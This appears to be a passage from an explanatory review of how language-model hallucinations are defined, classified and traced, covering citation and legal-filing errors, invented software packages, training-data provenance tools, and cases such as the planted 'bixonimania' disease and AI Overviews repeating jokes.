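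A false claim still counts as a hallucination when the model had no source to check it against. For example, a model with no documents to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues also work through a summary of an earnings report. According to the article, the fictional company TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed disrupted supply chains. The model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and that Smith praised its strong performance. They mark the revenue figure true and the other two claims false, so the summary contains hallucinations.

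### Claims that no source refutes

The article directly contradicts the claim that TechCorp beat expectations. The claim about Smith's praise is less clear. Liu and colleagues mark it false because it contradicts Smith's explanation of the shortfall, but an executive can blame supply chains for a shortfall and praise the company's performance in the same speech. If the article doesn't rule this out, the claim is false only under the rule in R that the article describes the events completely. Without that rule, T would return "unknown", and the claim wouldn't count as a hallucination.

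The paper claims to cover earlier definitions, but it covers unsupported additions only by assuming that the source is complete. Under that assumption, everything a summary adds counts as false, even the correct year, 2016. Without it, the definition would allow any invention that the source doesn't contradict.

The paper's Freedonia example shows this gap. A model is given a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, but still answers that its capital is Freedstadt and its population is two million. Checked against the document, the claim about the capital is false and the claim about the population is "unknown". The whole answer counts as a hallucination because of the capital. If the model had given only the population, its answer would not have counted as a hallucination, even though the model would have made up the population of a country that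 doesn't exist.

Liu and colleagues made this choice because they want annotators to mark a claim they can't evaluate as unknown rather than automatically judge it false. A missing record is weak evidence that a claim is false when the source is incomplete. The simplest solution is to keep the verdicts separate and decide afterwards which ones to accept. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and accepts only the supported ones. Readers can still tell how many claims the evidence refuted and how many it failed to confirm.

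### The same output from different causes

The second problem is that the formula doesn't match the explanation around it. Liu and colleagues intend "hallucination" to mean only errors in a model's picture of the world. They distinguish these from planning errors, where the picture is right but the action is poor, and from incentive errors, where a model may represent its uncertainty internally but has learned to sound confident anyway.

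The formula can't make that distinction because it takes in only the input, the output's claims and the reference world, not the model's internal state. Suppose two models both name Murakami as the 2023 laureate, one because it has stored the wrong name and the other because its training rewarded confident guesses. Both hallucinate according to the formula, since they make the same false claim, but the explanation excludes the second model.

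Elsewhere, the paper seems to favor the formula. It says that a model with an excellent internal picture could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements under partial information", which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion. It is more workable to use the formula to determine whether an output is a hallucination and to investigate the cause separately, because an annotator needs only the output and the reference source to apply the formula.

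### Objections and limits

One of the three rival views that Liu and colleagues reply to defines hallucination by misplaced confidence. They argue that an agent unaware of a web page's "Submit" button might admit that it is unsure how to proceed, but would still fail the task. The example shows that honesty about uncertainty doesn't make a system competent, but it is a weak answer to the question of how to define hallucination. The agent has made no false claim, so by their own formula it has not hallucinated.

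They have a better answer to those who see retrieval as the cure. Retrieval changes V by giving the model access to more of the world, but it helps little with questions that no document answers, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

Liu and colleagues address a last objection, that a shared definition is unnecessary because summarizers, question-answering systems and web agents need different engineering. They agree that the engineering differs, but argue that a common framework explains why a remedy for one system works or fails in another. For instance, a model can become more faithful to documents and less accurate about the world, because the tests for faithfulness and accuracy use different choices of W.

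The paper acknowledges that its framework leaves much undecided. Evaluators still have to choose how to extract claims and how to treat hedged statements, since "X is likely true" is not the same claim as "X is true". Sources disagree, and any policy for ranking them may be subjective. Open-ended questions have no complete reference world, so the paper recommends checking outputs against a bounded, versioned source, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. Evaluators then measure consistency with that source rather than absolute truth.

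### Results from HalluWorld

The definition is easiest to apply where a program already records the state of the world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from three such settings: small tile maps with rooms, doors, fires and floods; chess positions; and long terminal logs of an AI agent carrying out software tasks. The questions test whether a model can report what is in front of it (perceptual), keep track of earlier observations (memory), predict or explain the effects of actions (causal), combine evidence from several places (compound), and recognize when the evidence is insufficient (uncertainty).

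These are the hallucination rates for two leading models of the time, both since succeeded, with extended reasoning switched on:

| Type of question | GPT-5.5, maps | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, maps | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Causal | 25.3% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 10.4% |
| Compound | 2.7% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 9.4% |
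| Uncertainty | 0.1% | 23.1% | 3.4% | 39.4% |
| Overall | 5.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rates in the two settings are nearly equal, but they do not show that its main weakness differed. On the maps it mostly failed to work out causes and effects, and in the terminal it mostly failed to acknowledge that the log did not contain enough information to answer the question.

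The benchmark also tests the conflict policy. Some maps contain notice boards, and the policy is that a model's own observations override them, but models often relied on the boards instead. On one of the benchmark's levels, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning hallucinated more often with an accurate board (42.0%) than with no board (28.4%), so false notices alone do not explain its errors. More than a third of the terminal questions also test whether a model gives a value that a later line in the log has replaced.

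Comparisons between reasoning and standard models are less trustworthy. In the terminal tests, the reasoning models could use up to 16,384 tokens and the standard models up to 256, and Liu and colleagues warn that this accounts for part of the gap. Another model, GPT-5.4, also wrote the terminal questions and rated whether each had a clear answer.

The uncertainty questions raise the problem of unknown claims again. The correct response to them is that one cannot tell, and HalluWorld counts a definite answer as a hallucination. But under the formal definition, a claim that the evidence leaves open is "unknown" and does not count. One could reconcile the two by reading every definite answer as also claiming, falsely, that the evidence is sufficient. Whether these answers count has a large effect on the result. By the published percentages, they made up about 24 of GPT-5.5's 31 errors in the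 terminal tests, and without them its rate would be 1.3% instead of 5.9%.

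## Separating invented things from wrong details about real things

An annotator can tell fabrications from factual errors by checking whether the thing named in a false claim exists. Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, one of the rulings that ChatGPT invented in Mata v. Avianca, is a fabrication. Bard's false claim about the James Webb telescope is a factual error, because the telescope exists.

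The test is easy to apply to rulings, books, people and places, because somebody usually keeps a list of them. Events are harder, because almost any factual error can be reworded as a claim about an event that never happened, such as "Webb's taking of the first exoplanet picture", and would then count as a fabrication. A workable limit is to count an event as a thing only if the reference source would have a separate record of it. Courts record each conviction, so the one that ChatGPT attributed to Brian Hood was a fabrication, even though the scandal around it was real. Webb's picture also has a record, so wrongly calling it the first is an error about a real thing.

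### The HAD taxonomy

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained models to detect, classify and correct hallucinations. Seven of their 11 types concern faithfulness. The other four concern factuality:

| Group | Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact contradiction | Factual recall error | A single wrong fact | The footballer Lionel Messi now plays for Barcelona |
| Fact contradiction | Factual inference error | Several facts confused or misread | A muddled account of why old cartoons show objects in a lighter colour before they move |
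| Fact fabrication | Fabricated entity | A thing that does not exist | An underwater crystal network, the "Sapphire Lattice", turns tropical seas turquoise |
| Fact fabrication | Fictional attribution | Made-up information about a real thing | Tsar Nicholas II negotiated secretly with Britain over a new form of monarchy in Eastern Europe |

Xu and colleagues call a hallucinated claim a contradiction if established knowledge directly refutes it, and a fabrication if not. They consider whether the thing described exists only afterwards, to divide the fabrications into types. Their category of fabrication is therefore broader than the one based on the existence test. If a model makes up a real scientist's opinion of jazz, they would call it a fabrication, but under the existence test it is at most a factual error, because the scientist exists.

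The two questions can also give conflicting answers. Varghese is an invented ruling, but its docket number belongs to a different case, so court records refute the citation. The ruling fits the type "fabricated entity" but not the group containing that type, which is for unverifiable information.

The boundary of fictional attribution is also unclear. The definition covers claims that reliable sources can't directly confirm or disprove, but the criteria for annotators add that one can refute these claims "through careful analysis and reasoning". The two are compatible only if annotators can tell direct refutation from refutation by careful reasoning, and the paper doesn't explain how to do so.

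The distinction matters for detection. The table below gives F1 scores for the larger of the two Qwen-based HAD models. F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Type | Model alone | With retrieved background text |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Factual inference error | 26.9 | 52.2 |
| Fabricated entity | 81.5 | 98.0 |
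| Fictional attribution | 70.5 | 87.9 |

The model often marked wrong details about real things as correct, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its limited background knowledge. The gap may be smaller in practice, because GPT-4o wrote the original errors on request, and an invention like "Sapphire Lattice" is easier to spot than an invented court ruling with a plausible name. Each row is also based on 54 to 74 test cases.

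### A citation field by field

A citation usually gives a work's authors, title, venue (the journal or conference), year and identifier, often a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that when models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often.

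A citation can also combine plausible parts that don't belong to any single work. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes citations that pair real conferences with titles they never published, recombine surnames from a field into new author lists, include correctly formatted DOIs that lead nowhere, or use titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

Researchers disagree about how much has to be wrong before a citation counts as hallucinated. The strictest standard comes from Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for citation checkers:

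S = 𝟙[title matches] × 𝟙[authors match] × 𝟙[identifier matches] × 𝟙[venue matches] × 𝟙[year matches]

Each term is 1 if the field matches the real record and 0 if it doesn't, so a single mismatch makes S zero and the citation is classed as "fake". The scoring allows some leeway for variant spellings of names and for papers that appeared first as preprints and later in a journal.

Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rates were 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard. These models have long since been replaced. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education research, uses the most cautious rule, counting a reference only if repeated searches find no corresponding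 publication and some of its details are verifiably fabricated.

Here is how the three rules would treat some hypothetical citations of the 2024 article on ChatGPT and Bard:

| Citation | Any field wrong | Two of three fields wrong | No such publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right except an invented DOI | Fake | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Right title, journal and DOI; wrong first author and year | Fake | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
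| Right first author, journal and year; a title that no article has | Fake | Not hallucinated, if compared with the real article | Hallucinated, unless the searcher accepts the real article as a match |

Shi and colleagues' rule suits a tool that warns reviewers about any reference in need of correction, but it is a poor measure of invention because it counts a wrong DOI the same as a work that doesn't exist. The choice of rule can affect a large share of cases. Before the final manual check, *Testing Our Foundations* had identified 239 candidate references whose titles matched nothing in a large database and 225 others, most of which gave a real title with inconsistent authors. Whether nearly half the candidates count as hallucinations therefore depends on whether wrong authors are enough.

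It is safer to record the fields first and choose the label afterwards:

1. Search separately for the title, the identifier, and the authors with the year. Note where and when.
2. Name the real work, if any, that the citation is closest to. An exact title is usually enough to identify it. If the title is only similar, the authors should match as well.
3. Mark each field as correct, wrong, missing or impossible to compare.
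4. Call the citation a fabrication only if no real work fits. Otherwise, count each wrong field as a factual error.

If the title leads to one paper and the DOI to another, the record should name both. Anyone who prefers a different threshold can then recalculate the result from the recorded fields without repeating the searches.

### When a search finds nothing

This procedure can fail because a search may miss a real work. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, found that many of them mistake recent papers for inventions. One group of models wrongly flagged at least 59% of the real papers from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose training data reach further into 2025, did not become less reliable on these papers. A model that relies on memory can mistake a paper newer than its training data for an invention. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in Mata,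 made the opposite mistake when he took Varghese, an invented case, for a real one.

Checkers also miss some fake citations. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPTZero's citation checker caught 72% of the fakes, both among citations the researchers had deliberately altered and among those from real manuscripts.

GPTZero also found faulty citations in a major report on AI by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (Hale, 2026). If a reference gives a real title but the wrong authors, readers can still find the work and judge whether it supports the report's argument. They can't do this if nothing in the reference leads to a real work.

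### Invented, misquoted and misrepresented authorities in court

Court decisions are good evidence on this question because a judge or an opposing lawyer has often looked up the authorities. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database has three main categories:

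- "Fabricated" is for authorities or other material that does not exist.
- "False quotes" is for invented quotations.
- "Misrepresented" is for real material that the filing describes wrongly.

A subcategory gives the kind of material, such as case law, legislation, scholarly writing or exhibits.

Each entry can include several of these categories, with a count for each. The entry for Mata lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Its summary mentions at least six non-existent rulings, so the ten may include other bogus cases that the fake opinions cited. For Coomer v. Lindell, a 2025 case in Colorado, Charlotin lists four fabricated cases, two false quotations and five misrepresented cases. An annotator who had to choose one label for that filing would probably choose "fabricated" and leave the other seven errors unrecorded.

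Some filings in Charlotin's database contain no invented cases. It lists only a false quotation for LaRoche v. Sterett, and only three misrepresented cases for Matter of Matos, where the court publicly censured the lawyer. The database's total therefore doesn't measure how many filings cite invented rulings or how many rulings were invented.

The existence test needs to specify what is being tested, because a quotation can be invented even when the ruling it is attributed to is real. Under the definitions used here, such a quotation is a fabrication, while a wrong account of what the ruling decided is a factual error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place, which dealt with the fabrication but kept the factual error. The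 court ordered him to pay $2,500.

A court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* makes the same distinction, requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A filer can confirm that a case exists by looking up its name, but must open the decision to check the citation fully and read the decision to check the filing's account of the law.

The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 listed on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total was 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly attributes the fall to better models and tools.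 That is plausible, though the fourth quarter was incomplete and newly found decisions may still raise the recent figures.

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of hallucination up to mid-December 2025, but that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Invented cases may be overrepresented because an opponent can expose one with a single failed search.

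### Whether claims about non-existent things are false

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Varghese held that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing." Something is clearly wrong with this sentence, but philosophers disagree about whether it is false.

Bertrand Russell's answer, in *On Denoting* (1905), is that it is. Russell's example was "The present King of France is bald", said at a time when France had no king. Russell analysed it as a claim that there is a present king of France, that there is only one, and that he is bald:

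∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

Russell read "The present king of France is bald" as claiming that France now has a king and that he is bald. France has no king, so the whole statement is false. Russell also treated ordinary names as shortened descriptions. On this view, "Varghese" means something like "the ruling called Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and the chatbot's sentence about it is false because no such ruling exists.

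P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that someone who calls the king bald takes his existence for granted rather than asserting it. If there is no king, the question of whether the statement is true does not arise. On this view, the chatbot's sentence about Varghese is neither true nor false.

The choice affects what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues' formal definition counts only false claims, so on Strawson's view it would miss the sentence about what Varghese held. Their third value, "unknown", doesn't fit either, because it is for claims that the evidence leaves open, and no evidence is missing here. The solution is to separate out the unstated claim that a ruling called Varghese exists, which both philosophers would call false.

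The choice also affects the score. Suppose an answer makes five true claims about real cases, one false claim that Varghese exists, and four claims about its contents. If claims about the contents of a nonexistent case are false, as Russell's view implies, the answer scores five out of ten, or 50%. If they are neither true nor false and are left out of the count, it scores five out of six, or 83%.

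Negative statements are a problem for Russell's approach. "Varghese has not been overruled" could mean that there is such a ruling and no court has overruled it, which is false. It could also mean that no court has overruled a ruling of that name, which is true because there is no such ruling. An annotator who chose the second reading would mark the chatbot's statement as correct even though the chatbot had invented the ruling.

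The simplest labelling policy is to record the claim that something exists as false once, and mark every claim that depends on it "no such thing". The number of dependent claims should appear beside the score. This way, one invented ruling isn't counted as five separate mistakes, but readers can still see how much of the answer described something that doesn't exist. The same mark applies to the author and year of an invented book, since there is no real book to check them against.

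### What newer models still get wrong

Invented references have reached the scientific literature in large numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

The newest models, however, seldom produce such references. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 had ChatGPT write short literature reviews, searched for each cited work, and found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models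 rarely fabricated a citation.

Queen and Zou classify the finding as "expired", meaning that by their fitted trend no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. They note that some models still fabricate citations. Invented software package names and hallucinations about niche subjects have become less common but persist. The result is compatible with the many fake references in papers from 2025, since those papers were written before the 2026 models were released.

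A low rate of fabricated citations also does not measure how often a model gives the wrong DOI for a real work, or cites a real work for a claim it does not support. If fabricated citations keep getting rarer, these errors will probably make up a larger share of the remaining citation errors, and searching for the title will not reveal them.

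## Tracing where a false statement came from

Looking up a cited work can show that it doesn't exist, but not why a model cited it. The model may have garbled a real reference, copied an incorrect one from a web page, or invented one. To find out, researchers compare false statements with the text the model was trained on, but only if they can search that text or something close to it.

### HALoGEN's three types

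Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 answers from 14 language models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. Programs split the answers into small claims and checked each one against a fixed source. The researchers then took samples of the false claims, searched large collections of training text for them, and proposed three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
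- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was in the training data, or a fact that loses its meaning out of context.
- **Type C:** neither a correct nor an incorrect version was there, and the model over-generalized.

If Bard's mistake about the James Webb telescope came from a garbled version of NASA's announcement, it was a Type B error, a true fact taken out of context.

### Invented software packages

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. A Python program usually begins by importing packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published, and models sometimes import packages that don't exist. Ravichander and colleagues gave models programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and looked up every imported package in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. For eight models, they then searched a body of training text for the names that PyPI didn't list:

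| Model | Text searched | Missing names found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Many of these names were therefore not new. The researchers read the matching documents for five packages per model. Some names belonged to a file inside somebody's own project, where the import works only within that project. Others were functions inside a different package, packages no longer in use, or parts of programs in other languages.

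Some of the packages counted as hallucinated were real ones that PyPI lists under another name. Two of the Llama models, for example, imported "rest_framework", the correct import name for a popular package that PyPI lists as "djangorestframework". Churilov (2026) corrected the same mistake in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. An earlier version of the study listed 127 names as invented by all five models tested, but 26 of them were correct imports. The revised list has 104.

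*The Range Shrinks* is also the best guide to current models. Churilov checked the packages the 2026 models named against the live Python and JavaScript registries and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of mentions were hallucinations, about the same rate as commercial models in 2024. An older study of 16 commercial and open models, summarized in *PackMonitor* (2026), found a rate of 19.7%. These errors carry an unusual risk because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the hallucinated names Churilov tracked, and one came to host malware.

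HALoGEN's result shows that a package name can be missing from every registry and still occur in the training text, as 28 of OLMo's 73 did. This is a problem for *Importing Phantoms* (2025), which defines a package hallucination as an import on which the model "could not have been trained", but in practice tests whether the package is missing from the registry or entered it after the model's training data end.

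### Senators, impossible meetings and summaries

Other kinds of error had different origins. One set of prompts asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no, but models often named a senator. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 such errors from Llama and OLMo models. They counted an error as Type A if the training text included a Wikipedia article with the senator's real college. Type A errors were common among the Llama models.

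In another set of questions, the researchers asked about the "famous meeting" between two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and counted a meeting as Type B if both names occurred in a single document. This test is generous, since a page can mention two people for unrelated reasons. Very few meetings passed even this test, so the models probably hadn't read about them anywhere.

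In the study of meetings, Type A unusually required only that the training text give both people's dates of birth and death, from which a model could work out that they never met. The text did not have to state the correct fact itself, so there may have been no document saying that Nietzsche and Watt did not meet.

The researchers read 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the more reliable models. In 83% the model had misrepresented the article (intrinsic errors), and in 17% it had added something from outside (extrinsic errors). One model, OLMo 7B, made 11 of the 17 additions, and 46% of a further sample of 50 of its errors were extrinsic, so the 83% figure reflects this mix of models more than summarizing in general. For each of OLMo's additions they could check, the researchers read ten relevant documents from its training data and found no support for any of them.

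An error caused by misreading an article in the prompt doesn't fit Types A, B or C, because the prompt contained the correct information. Ravichander and colleagues therefore treat unsupported inferences from a supplied text as a fourth source of error.

### Comparison with the popular list

The three types resemble the popular list of factual errors, fabrication and misinformation. Type A covers things the model could have got right, Type B covers misinformation it absorbed, and Ravichander and colleagues describe Type C as fabrication. But all three types are defined by what the training data contained about the claim, which gives the scheme the single basis of division that Frické requires and the popular list lacks. Classifying an accusation like the one against Jonathan Turley would not require deciding first whether harm or invention matters more.

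The origin of a false statement corresponds only approximately to the popular categories. The existence test classifies a nonexistent package as a fabrication whether the model made up its name or copied it from somebody's project.

The types also overlap. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of training data that include both news articles correctly placing Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites placing it in Kenya. A model that answers "Kenya" has made an error of both Type A and Type B. The overlap arises because the scheme combines two yes-or-no questions, and it disappears if annotators record the answers separately:

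| | A false version is in the data | No false version is in the data |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct version is in the data** | A and B | A only |
| **The correct version is not in the data** | B only | C |

Each false claim now belongs in exactly one cell. Many errors about well-known subjects would probably fall in the "A and B" cell, since the web contains both the truth and plenty of mistakes about anything famous. Bard's error would probably go there too, because the 2004 picture of an exoplanet is well documented. A study that reported one type per error would have to choose A or B for each of these errors, and its totals would depend on those choices.

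When a model invents something, it is often unclear what the correct version would be. Varghese v. China Southern Airlines is an invented case, so the training data could not have included a true sentence about its contents. In the package study, the researchers searched only for the false names, so the 45 OLMo names they didn't find could be Type A or Type C.

Another weakness of the searches is that only OLMo's developers had published their model's training data. For the Llama models, the researchers searched C4, a public collection of web pages, and for the GPT models they searched OpenWebText, an open imitation of the training data for the much older GPT-2. A name missing from C4 could have been elsewhere in Llama's training data, and a name found in OpenWebText may never have been in GPT-4's. Only the 38% for OLMo comes from searching the model's own training data. The 72% for Llama-3-70B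 comes from searching C4 and is based on 29 names.

### From a matching document to a cause

OLMo's open data have since made tracing much easier. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with everything the model trained on, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all that text for each answer would take too long, so the developers index it in advance by listing every starting point in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. The tool can then quickly find stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each, on average within five seconds. For example, when OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the pages that contain the same words and judge how reliable they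 are.

Word-for-word matching misses a source that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens once the variables had been renamed, because each new name breaks the match.

Even a perfect match does not prove that the document caused the model's statement, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users against assuming that it does. The model might have produced the same sentence without ever seeing the document. Testing this would require removing the document from the training data, training the model again and repeating the question. Doing so for every error by a large model would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate from the model's internal numbers how its answer would change if a given document had been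 left out of training.

These estimates can mislead because, as *Under the Influence* (2026) points out, a document may score highly for sharing an incidental feature with the question. A page about a school trip to Alaska could score highly for the accusation against Turley just because both mention a trip to Alaska. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a simple keyword search does better than such methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. That study trains models on made-up facts, so the researchers know exactly which documents each fact came from.

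*DATE-LM* (2025) reports the more direct test, in which models were retrained without the documents that attribution methods had identified. Their factual predictions changed more than when other documents were removed. *HALoGEN* leaves causal tests like this to future work. *DebugLM* (2026) instead trains a model to report which dataset an answer came from. This could narrow the search, but a dataset may contain millions of documents.

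### Errors that a model learns from itself

Removing every falsehood from the training data would not end hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the data had none. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that errors can arise later, for instance when developers fine-tune a model on facts that are new to it.

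Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found a source of error that HALoGEN's types don't cover. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by having a model attempt a question several times and rewarding the attempts that end in the right answer. The reward makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including any false statements. For example, a model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, abandon that claim and answer the question correctly, and the whole text would still be rewarded.

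To measure the effect, Atmakuru and Goyal turned each false statement h into a multiple-choice question and put it to saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Their memorization score is

m(h) = [1/(T − p)] × Σ a(Mⱼ, h) − a(Mₚ, h), summed over j = p + 1, …, T

Here p is the training step at which the model wrote h, T is the last step, and Mⱼ is the model at step j. The term a is 1 if the model picks h and 0 otherwise. The score is the average rate of picking h after the model wrote it minus the rate just before.

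Across six open models and two sets of questions, the score averaged 4.83 percentage points for false statements in rewarded attempts and 0.17 points for false statements that the models wrote in answer to questions outside the training set. The models memorized false statements about as strongly even when they had immediately retracted them. Picking an option on a test is easier than writing the statement unprompted, so the score doesn't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. But the models also became more likely to write the statements themselves when given the original question, which suggests that the effect is not just a product of the test.

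The model generated the sentence "Mount Everest is in Arizona" and was then trained on it. Someone who searched only the original training text would not find the sentence and might wrongly call the error Type C.

### A disease planted on the web

The false claim that bixonimania exists has a known source because a researcher planted it deliberately. Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg in Sweden wanted to show medical students how information gets into language models. In early 2024 her team invented the eye condition, supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review.

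The preprints were full of warnings that they were fake. One stated, "This entire paper is made up." In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists a lead author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser", a university that doesn't exist, and an acknowledgement of colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024, relying on a report in Nature. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini described it as "a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

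Some of these answers came from questions that already contained the word "bixonimania". *Importing Phantoms* would call these errors induced, because the prompt names the thing that doesn't exist. Natural errors, in which the model brings it up first, also occurred. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, a chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and eventually bixonimania after she mentioned long hours at a screen. A peer-reviewed paper later cited the condition as real, which gave chatbots a more respectable source for it. The journal has since retracted that paper.

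Osmanovic Thunström mainly explains the result through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. The dates suggest a different source for the earliest answers. The first preprint went online on 26 April 2024 and the second in May, and developers normally need months to gather data and train a model. The chatbots that answered in April had probably found the blog posts, and perhaps the first preprint, by searching the web. If so, the falsehood was in the material supplied with the question, not in the training data, and HALoGEN's Type B would not cover it. Later models may well have learned about the disease in training.

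### Bees in the computer

The second case certainly involved web search, because it came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In February 2025 the Australian journalist Alex Kidman searched for "bees in my computer" and got an overview claiming that modern computers run on microscopic bees. In *No, your computer isn't powered by tiny microscopic bees* (Alex Reviews Tech), Kidman traces the claim to an April Fools' post from 2021. Others had noticed the overview before he did, and the result seemed to vary by country.

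Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* reports that a Google AI overview repeated a joke by the journalist Ben Black as fact. Black had written in 2020 that Guinness World Records had recognized the Welsh town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre.

Google already knew about the problem nine months before the bees appeared. After an overview recommended eating rocks, the company explained in a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, that hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical piece that a geological software company had republished, and the overview had "faithfully linked" to it. Google said it had already limited satirical content in overviews.

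### Whether a copied falsehood is a hallucination

Google says its AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" because it built them to show only information that top web results support. It attributes their errors to misread questions, misread web pages or a shortage of good sources.

Bang and colleagues would also say no, since their definition excludes whatever the training data support. They apply this to TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark whose questions, Cossio explains, target common misconceptions. A model that repeats a popular myth fails the test, but Bang and colleagues call that a failure of factuality and object to others treating TruthfulQA as a hallucination benchmark. They also think it is no longer a useful test, because models have trained on its questions and some of its official answers are wrong. Their point that different errors need different remedies applies here too, since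 better sources would have prevented the bee error.

Other researchers count the repetition of false training data as hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy* opens with the bees as an example of AI hallucination, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* lists such repetition among hallucination's causes. Ravichander and colleagues give it its own type. The reader is misled whether the model repeated a false statement or invented it, and an annotator can find out that a disease doesn't exist without searching the training data. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, nobody has generally established, even for widely used benchmarks, that the questions can be answered from a model's training data.

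Neither case is a good example of faithful copying, because the systems repeated the claims without the context that made them harmless. That omission is the second half of Type B. A faithful summary of the paper would include its statement that it was made up, and a faithful account of the April Fools' post would mention that it was a joke.

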